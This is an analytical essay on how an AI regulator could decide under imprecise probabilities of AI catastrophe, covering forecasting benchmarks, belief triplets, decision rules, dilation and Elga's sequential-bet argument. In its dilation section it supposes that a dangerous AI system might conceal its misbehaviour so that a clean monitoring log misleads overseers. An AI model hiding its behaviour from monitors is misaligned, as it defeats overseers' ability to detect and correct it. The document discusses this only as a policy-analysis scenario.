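ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

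The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasters stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is correct within its limits.

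The market questions raise another doubt because entrants see the current market price before they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price they saw and none reliably beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A system could therefore score well on these questions mostly by copying the price. No market offers a reliable price for extinction, because nobody could collect on a correct bet.

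A live comparison supports the ForecastBench result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. On ordinary questions, then, AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters or come very close.

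These records still have gaps in the areas AIRO needs. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the resolved questions skew towards the shortest periods. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Arguments about AI danger are largely chains of such questions.

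AI forecasters are also least accurate about AI. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Todd notes that in September OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

The systems with the best records also differ from those behind AIRO in that they are usually built specially by forecasting companies, with their own methods of search and analysis. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind them. A regulator who weighted AIRO's 12.3% estimate for 2100 by the record of Cassi's system would be relying on a different forecaster's record.

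### Lohn's triplets

The evidence gives so little basis for choosing weights that an analyst may want experts to report their ignorance directly. *Beyond P(doom)* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to do this.

Lohn describes a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Lohn writes what you know about rolling a star as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three values add up to 1, and here they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in the event is C, and its Plausibility is 1−N, the share that the evidence has not ruled out. Rolling a star therefore has a Belief of 17% and a Plausibility of 67%.

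Lohn calculates probability as C/(C+N), so very different triplets can give the same probability. An estimate of 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the expert claims to know everything relevant, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the expert claims to know almost nothing. The formula works poorly at the extremes, because an expert with slight evidence of danger and none of safety, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99], gets a probability of 100%.

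Lohn discounts an expert's estimate by multiplying C and N by the expert's reliability and assigning the rest to ignorance. A 20% estimate with no ignorance is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. At an illustrative reliability of 30%, it becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], with a Belief of 6% and a Plausibility of 76%. A contamination class around 20% with ε = 0.7 gives the same interval.

Lohn then combines two hypothetical experts who estimate 15% and 20%. If both claim complete knowledge, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the calculation goes as follows:

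- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both support safety: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Yager's rule assigns the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remainder by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. When experts admit some ignorance, certainty from one combined with ignorance from the other counts as certainty. The table shows Belief and Plausibility for three readings of the same two estimates:

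| What the rest of each estimate means | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| Certainty of safety | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
| Certainty of safety, at 30% reliability | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

Lohn warns that it is not always appropriate to treat these pairs as lower and upper probabilities, because combining conflicting evidence can make that interpretation invalid. In the middle row, for example, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Used as a credal set, that single value would exclude both experts' opinions.

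The 4.2% comes from multiplying the experts' odds, (15/85) × (20/80) = 0.044. This would be correct if both had started from even odds and then found independent evidence of safety. If they had both started from 1%, each would have found evidence of danger, and the correct combination would be

(15/85) × (20/80) ÷ (1/99) = 4.4, a probability of 81%.

The rule gives the same answer in both cases because it does not ask where the experts started.

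The independence of the sources matters just as much. For the three XPT estimates at 30% reliability, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 2.3% and a Plausibility of 37%. Ignorance falls from 70% to 35% only because there are three sources. If a hundred people repeated the 3% estimate, each with 30% reliability, the Plausibility of extinction would fall below 1 in 100 trillion, while the hull of their answers would be 3%.

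Lohn restricts both rules to independent assessments, but people who estimate AI danger have mostly read the same arguments. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which applies the geometric pool to triplets. It combines the two discounted estimates into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Pooling identical estimates returns the same estimate, not a stronger one. Lohn says this method has "external Bayesianity" and defines the term to mean that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. The term normally means that pooling before a shared update gives the same result as pooling after it.

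The brief's questions for experts are more useful than its rules for combining their answers. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. One expert's answers form a credal set from C to 1−N without being combined with anyone else's. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, who began at 0.1% and 25%, could share a Belief of 0.05% if their triplets were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn knew of no study that had asked AI risk forecasters these questions.

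## How the width of the set determines indecision

A regulator needs a decision rule to turn a set of probabilities into an action. With a single probability, the regulator chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, but a set gives each action a range of expected losses. Suppose the regulator uses the narrow XPT set (0.38% to 3%) and assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 99 to a miss. Letting the system run then has an expected loss between 0.38 and 2.97, and restricting it has one between 0.97 and 0.996. These ranges overlap, and decision theorists disagree about what to do when that happens.

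### Four decision rules

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main proposals. In terms of losses, four of them are:

- Maximin finds the largest expected loss that each action has anywhere in the set, and chooses the action for which this figure is smallest.
- E-admissibility, which Levi defends, permits an action if at least one probability in the set makes it the best of all the available actions.
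- Maximality, which Walley defends, permits an action unless some single alternative is better at every probability in the set.
- Interval dominance permits an action unless its smallest expected loss is larger than some alternative's largest expected loss.

If the set contains only one probability, all four rules give the same answer as ordinary expected loss. With more than one, E-admissibility and maximality are "fundamentally different", according to *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), but they differ only when there are at least three actions.

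With two actions, E-admissibility and maximality both exclude an action only when the other is better at every probability in the set, so both rules are indecisive exactly when the threshold F/M lies between the lower and upper odds. Interval dominance gives the same result for the regulator's two actions, because the expected loss from letting the system run rises with the probability of danger while the expected loss from restriction falls. At the lower probability, letting the system run has its smallest expected loss and restriction has its largest, so comparing the two ranges is the same as comparing the two actions at that probability.

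Troffaes shows how the rules differ using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads, another pays 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. E-admissibility permits these three. Maximality also permits a bet that pays 2.35 either way, and interval dominance permits a fifth bet as well. Maximin chooses the bet that pays 2.35, although at every probability of heads one of the first three bets has an expected gain of at least 2.4. Maximin can therefore choose an action that is not the best under any probability in the set.

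### Adding closer monitoring

Suppose that the regulator can also let the system run under closer monitoring. This costs 0.6 if the system is safe. If the system is dangerous, monitoring prevents some of the harm and reduces the loss from 99 to a smaller figure. The table shows what each rule does with monitoring under the narrow set, depending on how much harm is left:

| Loss if dangerous, with monitoring | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance | Maximin |
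|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | permits it | permits it | permits it | chooses it |
| 20 | permits it | permits it | permits it | restricts instead |
| 50 | excludes it | permits it | permits it | restricts instead |
| 90 | excludes it | excludes it | permits it | restricts instead |

When monitoring leaves a loss of 50, it is not the best action at any probability. At 1%, letting the system run and restricting it both have an expected loss of 0.99, while monitoring has one of 1.09. At every other probability, the gap between monitoring and the better alternative is larger. Monitoring is therefore not E-admissible, but it is maximal because neither alternative is better throughout the set. At 3%, monitoring has a lower expected loss than letting the system run (2.08 against 2.97), and at 0.38% it has a lower expected loss than restriction (0.79 against 0.996).

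Troffaes gives an argument against keeping actions such as monitoring, which maximality permits but E-admissibility rules out. If the regulator tossed a fair coin to choose between restricting the system and letting it run, the expected loss would be 0.5 if the system is safe and 49.5 if it is dangerous. The corresponding losses from monitoring would be 0.6 and 50, so the coin toss is better in both cases. Once randomised choices are allowed, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same actions. But few regulators could defend tossing a coin over public safety, and without that option there is a reasonable case for keeping monitoring available, as maximality does.

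In this example, widening the set changes which monitoring is permitted under maximality but not under E-admissibility. E-admissibility permits monitoring only if it cuts the loss to about 40 or less, and this limit is the same for the narrow set and the wide one (about 1 in a million to 37%) because both contain 1%. Under maximality, the limit is about 80 for the narrow set and 98 for the wide set. A regulator who applies maximality to the wide set may therefore choose monitoring that prevents almost none of the harm.

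Interval dominance is weaker still. Troffaes suggests that it leaves too many options, but recommends it as a quick first filter because it needs far fewer calculations when there are many options. He first removes any option that another beats or equals in every circumstance. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that, without this step, interval dominance can permit an option that is worse than an alternative whatever happens.

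### How often a set is indecisive

With only restriction and release available, the position of the threshold decides everything, so the frequency of indecision depends on which thresholds a regulator meets. Suppose that they are spread evenly in logarithm from odds of 1 to 10,000 up to 1 to 1. A miss is then equally likely to be between 1 and 10 times as bad as a false alarm, between 10 and 100 times as bad, and so on up to 10,000. This range covers four powers of ten, and the share of indecisive problems is

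(width of the part of the set that lies inside the range) / 4.

Each power of ten that a set covers inside the four-power range makes it indecisive in another 25% of problems. The narrow set lies inside the range and covers 0.91 powers of ten, so it is indecisive in 23% of problems. The wide set starts below the range and ends at odds of 1 to 1.7, so it covers 3.77 powers of ten inside the range and is indecisive in 94%. A set spanning the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, from 0.12% to 20%, would be indecisive in 58%.

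The two sets also differ in which option they support when they settle a problem. Every probability in the narrow set supports restriction in 40% of the problems and release in 38%. The wide set settles 6% of the problems, all in favor of release. It never supports restriction because its lower end is below every threshold in the range. A regulator using the wide set therefore cannot show that precaution is required without further evidence.

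The even spread is an assumption, since nobody has surveyed the thresholds that AI regulators face. Other assumptions give different frequencies:

| Thresholds (odds) | Spread | Narrow set indecisive | Wide set indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 up to 1 to 1 | even in logarithm | 23% | 94% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 up to 1 to 1 | even in logarithm | 15% | 96% |
| 1 to 1,000 up to 1 to 10 | even in logarithm | 45% | 100% |
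| 1 to 1,000,000 up to 1 to 10,000 | even in logarithm | 0% | 100% |
| centred on 1 to 100 | bell curve in logarithm, standard deviation tenfold | 35% | 96% |
| 1 to 10,000 up to 1 to 1 | even in odds | 2.7% | 59% |

The figure for the narrow set varies greatly, depending on whether its short interval lies where the thresholds are concentrated. The figure for the wide set stays above 90% except in the last row. Spreading the thresholds evenly in odds puts nine tenths of them above 1 to 10, where a miss is less than ten times as bad as a false alarm. Few decisions about catastrophic risk have such a low ratio. For human extinction, a miss may be more than 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the fourth row. In that case, the narrow set always supports restriction and the wide set is always indecisive.

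The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis in decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that sets are used partly to represent cases in which the options cannot be ranked, so a theory that leaves them unranked is working as intended. This reply is convincing for an occasional hard case, but less so when the set fails to rank the options in 94% of problems, because the regulator then learns almost nothing by consulting it.

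### How much evidence would settle the matter

Evidence can end the indecision by moving the whole set across the threshold. To make every probability favour restriction, the likelihood ratio λ must be large enough to lift the lower odds above the threshold. To make every probability favour release, it must be small enough to bring the upper odds below it:

λ > threshold / lower odds for restriction, λ < threshold / upper odds for release.

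The table gives the strength of the evidence needed, which is evidence of danger for restriction and evidence of safety for release:

| Threshold | Narrow set, to restrict | Narrow set, to release | Wide set, to restrict | Wide set, to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 31 to 1 | 1,060 to 1 | 587 to 1 |
| 1% | 2.6 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 10,700 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 10% | 29 to 1 | none | 118,000 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |

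When the threshold lies inside the set, evidence must lower the odds of danger by some factor before every prior favors release, or raise them by another factor before every prior favors restriction. These two factors multiply to the ratio of the upper odds to the lower odds. The width of the set therefore measures the total evidence separating unanimous release from unanimous restriction. Moving the threshold within the set changes how much of that total each verdict requires, but not the total itself.

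In the regulator's safety test, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a pass has one of 0.53. One failure makes the narrow set unanimous for restriction. The wide set becomes unanimous only after five failures in a row, because four give a ratio of 10,000, just below the required ratio. Unanimity for release takes two passes with the narrow set and seven with the wide set.

Real results would be mixed. If the system is dangerous, it would take about two tests on average to settle on restriction with the narrow set and about a dozen with the wide one. If the system is safe, it would take about three tests to settle on release with the narrow set and about nine with the wide one. These figures apply only if the results are independent. If the system fails repeatedly because of one flaw in the test, five failures may provide little more evidence than one.

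With the wide set, restriction requires evidence about 180 times as strong as release does, because the set's lower end is four powers of ten below the 1% threshold while its upper end is less than two above it. Extending the lower end of a set makes restriction harder to justify without changing the case for release.

### How maximin uses the two ends

Maximin nearly always gives an answer, even for a set that runs from 0 to 1. For the regulator's two actions, the worst case for letting the system run is the upper probability, with an expected loss of (upper p) × M. The worst case for restriction is the lower probability, with an expected loss of (1 − lower p) × F. Maximin therefore restricts the system when

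upper p / (1 − lower p) > F/M.

For low probabilities the denominator is close to 1, so the lower end of the set hardly matters. Maximin acts as if the probability of danger were

upper p / (1 − lower p + upper p),

which is 2.9% for the narrow set and 27% for the wide one. Raising the lower end of the wide set from 1 in a million to 0.38%, a 4,000-fold increase, changes the 27.0% only to 27.1%. Halving the upper end from 37% to 18.5% reduces it to 15.6%. If the regulator admitted Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the figure would rise to 50%, and the regulator would restrict any system for which a miss was worse than a false alarm.

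Under maximin, therefore, near-zero estimates can have almost no influence while the highest estimate almost determines the result. A sceptic who publishes an estimate of 1 in a billion can make E-admissibility indecisive more often but has no noticeable effect on maximin. With thresholds spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1:10,000 to 1:1, maximin restricts the system in 99% of the problems on which the narrow set is divided and 95% of those on which the wide set is divided. In practice, a regulator who adopts maximin has chosen to count disagreement in favour of precaution.

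The lowest estimate loses even this slight influence if a dangerous system still does some harm when restricted, and that harm is larger than the loss from a false alarm. The calculations so far set this harm at zero. Both actions then have their worst case at the upper probability, so maximin amounts to treating the highest estimate as correct. For the wide set, that means acting on 37% instead of 27%. The results under E-admissibility and maximality do not change, because both rules compare the actions at each probability, where the unavoidable harm cancels.

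Under the other three rules, as Troffaes points out, narrowing the set can remove permitted actions but never add any. Under maximin, narrowing the set can switch the permitted action to the opposite one. At a threshold of 10%, maximin leads to restricting the system under the wide set and letting it run under the narrow set, which lies entirely inside the wide one.

### Dilation: when evidence creates indecision

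The calculations about evidence assume that everyone agrees on what a test result means. Without that agreement, evidence can cause dilation, as the painted coin did, widening the set whatever the result. Monitoring an AI system could have the same effect.

Suppose every member of the regulator's set assigns danger a probability of 0.8%. At a threshold of 1%, letting the system run is the better choice under all of them. The regulator then looks at a log of the system's behaviour, which is either clean or contains minor violations. Every member assigns a 50% chance that a safe system produces a clean log. For a dangerous system, some members assign only a 25% chance, on the assumption that it would misbehave more. Others assign 75%, on the assumption that it would hide what it was doing.

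If the log is clean, the probability falls to 0.4% under priors that make misbehaviour likely in a dangerous system, and rises to 1.2% under priors that make concealment likely. If the log contains violations, the first group rises to 1.2% and the second falls to 0.4%. The set runs from 0.4% to 1.2% in either case, so a regulator whose priors all supported the same decision before the log was opened is certain to be indecisive after reading it.

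This conflicts with a well-known Bayesian result, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld trace to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. The result still holds for each prior in the set. Under a prior that makes misbehaviour likely, the regulator would let the system run after a clean log and restrict it after violations, which reduces the expected loss from 0.79 to 0.69. Under a prior that makes concealment likely, doing the opposite would reduce the expected loss by the same amount, but the regulator cannot follow both policies.

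Under maximin, reading the log makes the regulator worse off. After either result, the largest expected loss is 1.18 for letting the system run and 0.996 for restricting it, so the regulator restricts it. Before the log is opened, the expected loss from reading it and then restricting the system is 0.99 under every member of the set, compared with 0.79 for letting the system run without looking. A regulator who knew this in advance would accept up to 0.2 in additional expected loss to keep the log closed.

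Some philosophers see dilation as a reason to reject sets of probabilities. Roger White argues that someone who knows they will hold the same opinion after either result should already hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that two different sets can give the same interval for an event. After a clean log, the members at 1.2% are those that give concealment a high probability, and after violations they are those that give misbehaviour a high probability. Each member's probability before the log is the average of its possible later probabilities, so none has changed unreasonably.

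Pedersen and Wheeler stress in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation can occur only if the evidence leaves open some connection between the event and the result. They argue that the most startling examples describe events as independent while allowing a connection between them. This criticism does not apply to the log, because the members explicitly differ about the connection. Eva and Stern find in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so giving up sets of probabilities would not necessarily avoid the problem.

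In practice, a regulator risks paying for monitoring whose results nobody knows how to interpret. More logs of the same kind would push the camps further apart, since each would interpret them in its own way. Research on whether dangerous systems conceal their behaviour would be more useful because it could help the camps agree on a likelihood ratio.

### Elga's two bets

So far each decision has stood alone. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that sets of probabilities fail when decisions come one after another. Someone gives rain tomorrow a probability anywhere from 10% to 80%, cares only about money, and knows in advance that two bets will follow in quick succession:

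- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. With a single probability of rain, a person will accept A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they will always accept at least one. In the set, some probabilities favour each bet and others oppose it. E-admissibility and maximality therefore make each bet optional, and a person who follows them may refuse A and then B, giving up a certain $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for every event.

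The same thing can happen with AI policy. Suppose a regulator with the narrow set first decides whether to license a type of AI system. Licensing gains 1 if such systems are safe and loses 49 if they are dangerous. Later the regulator decides whether to fund a defence programme against similar systems built abroad, which costs 0.8 if they are safe and gains a net 79.2 if they are dangerous. The licence is worthwhile if the probability of danger is below 2%, and the programme is worthwhile if it is above 1%. Both thresholds lie inside the narrow set. The regulator could cite the AI experts' 3% to refuse the licence and then the superforecasters' 0.38% to refuse the programme. Approving both would have gained 0.2 if the systems are safe and 30.2 if they are dangerous.

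Elga considers several ways to prevent such a sequence and rejects them all. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the set, here 45%, but would then have to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. Anyone who thinks the evidence too vague for an exact probability should find an exact price just as odd. The set could instead narrow after each choice to fit what the person has done. But then choosing a raincoat would make people more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

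The remaining proposals Elga considers require people to plan their choices together, or to judge whole sequences of choices instead of single ones. Both would allow someone to refuse bet B if it came alone but not after refusing bet A. Yet B's possible gains and losses are the same in both cases, and the person cares about nothing else, so Elga sees no reason why a past refusal should matter.

### Replies to Elga

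Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends maximin against this argument, as does Chandler. A person who follows maximin can work out in advance how they will respond to bet B. If they have accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, whereas refusing it gives an expected loss of $5 at the 80% end of the set, so they will accept. If they have refused A, accepting B gives an expected loss of $7.50 at the 10% end, so they will refuse. The choice about A is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so the person takes both bets.

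In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded the point for maximin only, but noted that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as with the regulator's log. Chandler proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can permit a person to refuse both bets, even when they remember the first choice and are certain they will choose rationally later. These rules allow the person to accept or refuse bet B, so they cannot predict that choice by looking ahead.

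Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that the defence of maximin depends on predicting one's own choices. People who lack a definite probability tend to choose on a whim. They might accept a bet at ten o'clock, learn that the betting slips have blown away, and refuse the same bet five minutes later. Mahtani regards this instability as a mark of having a range of probabilities. If so, a theory that assumes perfectly predictable choices does not describe the people it was meant for. The objection applies less to a public body, which can publish its rule and have others hold it to that rule.

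Other replies accept that the rules permit refusing both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with sets of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view that a rule can be legitimate even if it permits both refusals. They also point out that reasoning like Elga's would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. The encyclopedia adds that a lack of good decision rules would not show that sets describe belief badly.

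Even if Elga's argument succeeded, it would not determine which single probability the regulator should use. Elga allows that different people may rationally hold different single probabilities on the same evidence, so both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% could be rational. The argument does show that a regulator must not cite one end of the set in one decision and the other end in the next without checking the decisions' combined effect.

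Pedersen and Wheeler object that Elga confuses choosing step by step with choosing a complete plan at the start. The two are equivalent for someone with a single probability but not for someone with a set of them. In Elga's story the person can only choose step by step. A regulator may be able to consider the licence and the defence programme together, so that refusing both is one of four packages. E-admissibility and maximality exclude that package because approving both is better whether or not the systems are dangerous. This works only if someone has the authority to make both decisions and can foresee the second when making the first. When one agency grants licences and another sets the defence budget years later, each may refuse, as its own set of probabilities permits, and the government as a whole then makes the double refusal that Elga warned about.

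## Choosing the width before the decision

A wide set of probabilities rarely settles a decision. Narrowing the set settles it partly by excluding some people's estimates, so an analyst who already knows the decision threshold can pick the set that gives the answer they want.

The regulator's threshold is 1%, and an analyst can get the result they want by choosing whose estimates to admit, without misreporting any of them. An analyst who wants restriction can argue that only AI experts understand the subject, and admit their XPT median of 3% and 75th percentile of 12%, so that every probability in the set is above the threshold. One who wants release can argue that only superforecasters have proven records, and admit their median of 0.38% and the 0.225% from those who also completed the later survey, which keeps the whole set below the threshold. One who would rather recommend nothing can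 admit both groups, because the set then includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold.

### Reliability and stakes

An early answer was to rank probability distributions by how well the evidence supports them, which Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, call "epistemic reliability". The decision maker sets a minimum reliability, discards every distribution below it and applies maximin to the rest. A higher minimum gives a smaller set and a greater risk of discarding the correct distribution.

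Suppose the regulator gives the XPT figures of 0.38%, 3%, 12% and 37% reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. With a minimum reliability of 0.5, the set runs from 0.38% to 3%, and a regulator using maximin acts as if the danger were 2.9%. With a minimum of 0.3, the set runs up to 12% and the regulator acts as if the danger were 10.8%. With a minimum of 0.1, the set runs up to 37% and the regulator acts as if the danger were 27%. The analyst can therefore still control the set by choosing the minimum, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin offer no formal rule for setting it.

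The decision theorist Brian Hill ties the minimum to what is at stake. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) starts from the maxim that the more important a decision is, the more confidence someone needs in a belief before relying on it. He represents beliefs by nested sets of probabilities. A person is more confident in a statement if it holds throughout a larger set. A "cautiousness coefficient" assigns a set to each level of stakes, and higher stakes never get a smaller set.

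Hill illustrates the rule with an urn of a million balls. The decision maker knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and the rest red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are red. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. Its worst expected result is a gain of $9,989.90 if the decision maker relies on the advisers, and a loss of $100 if the decision maker relies only on what is certain. A large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. Hill thinks it reasonable to trust the advisers and accept the small bet, but to ignore them and refuse the large one. Ordinary maximin cannot produce this pattern because it uses the same set of probabilities for both bets.

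Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, also argues that experts should supply the nested sets and policymakers should decide how cautious to be. With a single set, nobody can tell whether a narrow range reflects good evidence or a high tolerance for uncertainty. Two regulators who accept the same nested sets could still disagree over values, and so choose different sets for a dangerous system.

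### Hill's rule with the XPT figures

The XPT figures can supply four nested sets. The smallest contains only 1.07%, which is halfway between the two group medians in log odds. Around it lie the narrow set, the middle half of the AI experts' answers, and the wide set. Suppose that the regulator uses these as stand-ins for the danger of various AI systems, and that a miss is always 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the threshold 5%. Only the size of the losses changes from one system to the next. The schedule in the first two columns is hypothetical:

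| Loss from a miss | Set | If all members must agree | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | 1.07% | let it run | let it run |
| Up to $1 billion | 0.38% to 3% | let it run | let it run |
| Up to $10 billion | 0.25% to 12% | undecided | restrict |
| Above $10 billion | about 1 in a million to 37% | undecided | restrict |

Hill's framework works with either decision rule. Under maximin, higher stakes make the regulator more cautious. If every prior in the set must favor the same option, higher stakes make the regulator less able to decide, so the set helps least with the highest-stakes systems.

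The forecasters gave probabilities without ranking their confidence in them, so the order of the sets is the regulator's judgement. Hill compares nested sets to a scientific community with its leading members at the centre, then the professors, then all active researchers. For AI danger, people disagree about who belongs at the centre. The smallest set contains 0.38% if the superforecasters are at the centre and 3% if the AI experts are. At a threshold of 1%, those two choices lead to opposite decisions even when little is at stake.

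Extinction causes another difficulty because, in the version that Hill studies in detail, the stakes of an action depend on its worst possible outcome, however improbable. Any action that might end in human extinction then has the same very high stakes, and the regulator must always use the largest set. Hill allows other measures of stakes, such as one based on the whole choice instead of each action. A regulator could, for example, count only the harm that the decision might prevent.

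The rule also depends on what counts as one decision. A thousand of Hill's small bets on the same draw add up to the large bet, so someone who considers them one at a time can accept them all even if they would refuse the large bet. A regulator who licenses a thousand similar AI systems separately could do the same by using a narrow set of priors each time. If one body controls all the licences, it can avoid this by basing the width on their combined stakes.

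### Confidence levels in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, already reports something close to nested sets. It gives many of its findings one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. It also often states findings in phrases with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of 66% to 100% and "very unlikely" for 0 to 10%.

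*Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, shows how to use such findings in Hill's model. Its example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's fifth assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C with high confidence, and judged a value above 6 °C very unlikely with medium confidence. The medium-confidence set therefore contains only probability distributions that satisfy both findings. The high-confidence set is larger because its distributions have to satisfy only the first. In an illustration that fits these findings, the probability of more than 6 °C ranges from 0 to 10% at medium confidence and from 0 to 20% at high confidence.

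Bradley and colleagues found no example in the IPCC's reports of one question answered at two levels of confidence in this way. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes findings from 2021 that also mix levels across different ranges: a sensitivity of 2.5 to 4 °C is likely with high confidence, and one below 5 °C is very likely with medium confidence. An author who reports a single level chooses between a precise statement and a secure one, and may in effect choose which set of probabilities the reader uses. Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting several levels where possible, and asking policymakers at the start of an assessment which levels they need.

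Two groups of authors may also mean different things by "high confidence", and Bradley and colleagues accept that their proposal needs a common scale. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) developed the proposal for the IPCC. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the IPCC could not apply the model coherently and that trying to do so might mislead readers. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defends the proposal against criticism. A common scale would probably be harder to establish for AI danger, because forecasters share less evidence than climate scientists do and have no common institution that trains them to use the same words.

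### Letting the data set the width

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from one model and add the alternatives that would be hard to distinguish from it with the available data, so they don't have to ask anyone how confident they feel. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, apply this method to investors who distrust their own model of the economy.

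Detection error measures how hard it is to tell two models apart. If one of them generated the data, and each is equally likely to have done so, a statistician picks the model that makes the data more probable. The detection error is the chance that this choice is wrong. It is 50% when the data don't help distinguish the models, and it approaches zero as data accumulate. The analyst chooses a minimum error, say 10%, and admits every alternative model whose detection error is at least that high.

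In the simplest case, an alternative shifts the average growth of some quantity by a constant g, measured relative to the size of the random shocks. With a record of length N, Anderson and colleagues' bound becomes

detection error ≤ ½ exp(−g²N/8).

If the analyst holds this bound at 10%, the largest permitted shift g is about 3.6/√N. Quadrupling the data halves this limit, and the limit grows indefinitely as N approaches zero.

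This works well for the failure rate of an AI system, where the regulator chooses only the minimum error and the data determine how wide the set is. Suppose the base model has a failure rate of 1%. After 100 independent trials, the detection error for a rival rate of 5% is about 10%, so the set extends up to roughly 5%. After 1,000 trials, the error for a rival rate of 2% is 9%, so the set ends just below 2%.

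There are no such trials for extinction, so every pair of probabilities has a detection error of 50% and the method admits everything from 0 to 1. Knowing the outcome in 2100 would barely help, because a single yes-or-no result distinguishes probabilities poorly. With a base prior of 3%, a minimum error of 10% would still admit every probability from 0 to 83%. The method can set the width for a question about test results, but the width for extinction has to come from judgement.

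### The smallest change that reverses the decision

The regulator can also leave the width unspecified and calculate how wide the set would have to be to change the decision. The regulator then reports the smallest ε (for a contamination class) or k (for a density-ratio class) at which the best action under the base prior is no longer best under every prior in the set. Readers can compare that value with how much they doubt the base prior.

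Let p₀ be the base prior and t the threshold expressed as a probability. If p₀ is above t, the regulator restricts the system, and a contamination that rules out danger brings the lower end of the set down to the threshold when

ε = 1 − t/p₀.

If p₀ is below t, the regulator lets the system run, and a contamination that makes danger certain brings the upper end up to the threshold when

ε = (t − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

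For the density-ratio class, k is the ratio between the base odds and the threshold odds, with the larger on top. The results for the two XPT medians are:

| Base prior | Threshold | Decision under the base prior | Smallest ε | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | restrict | 0.67 | 3.1 |
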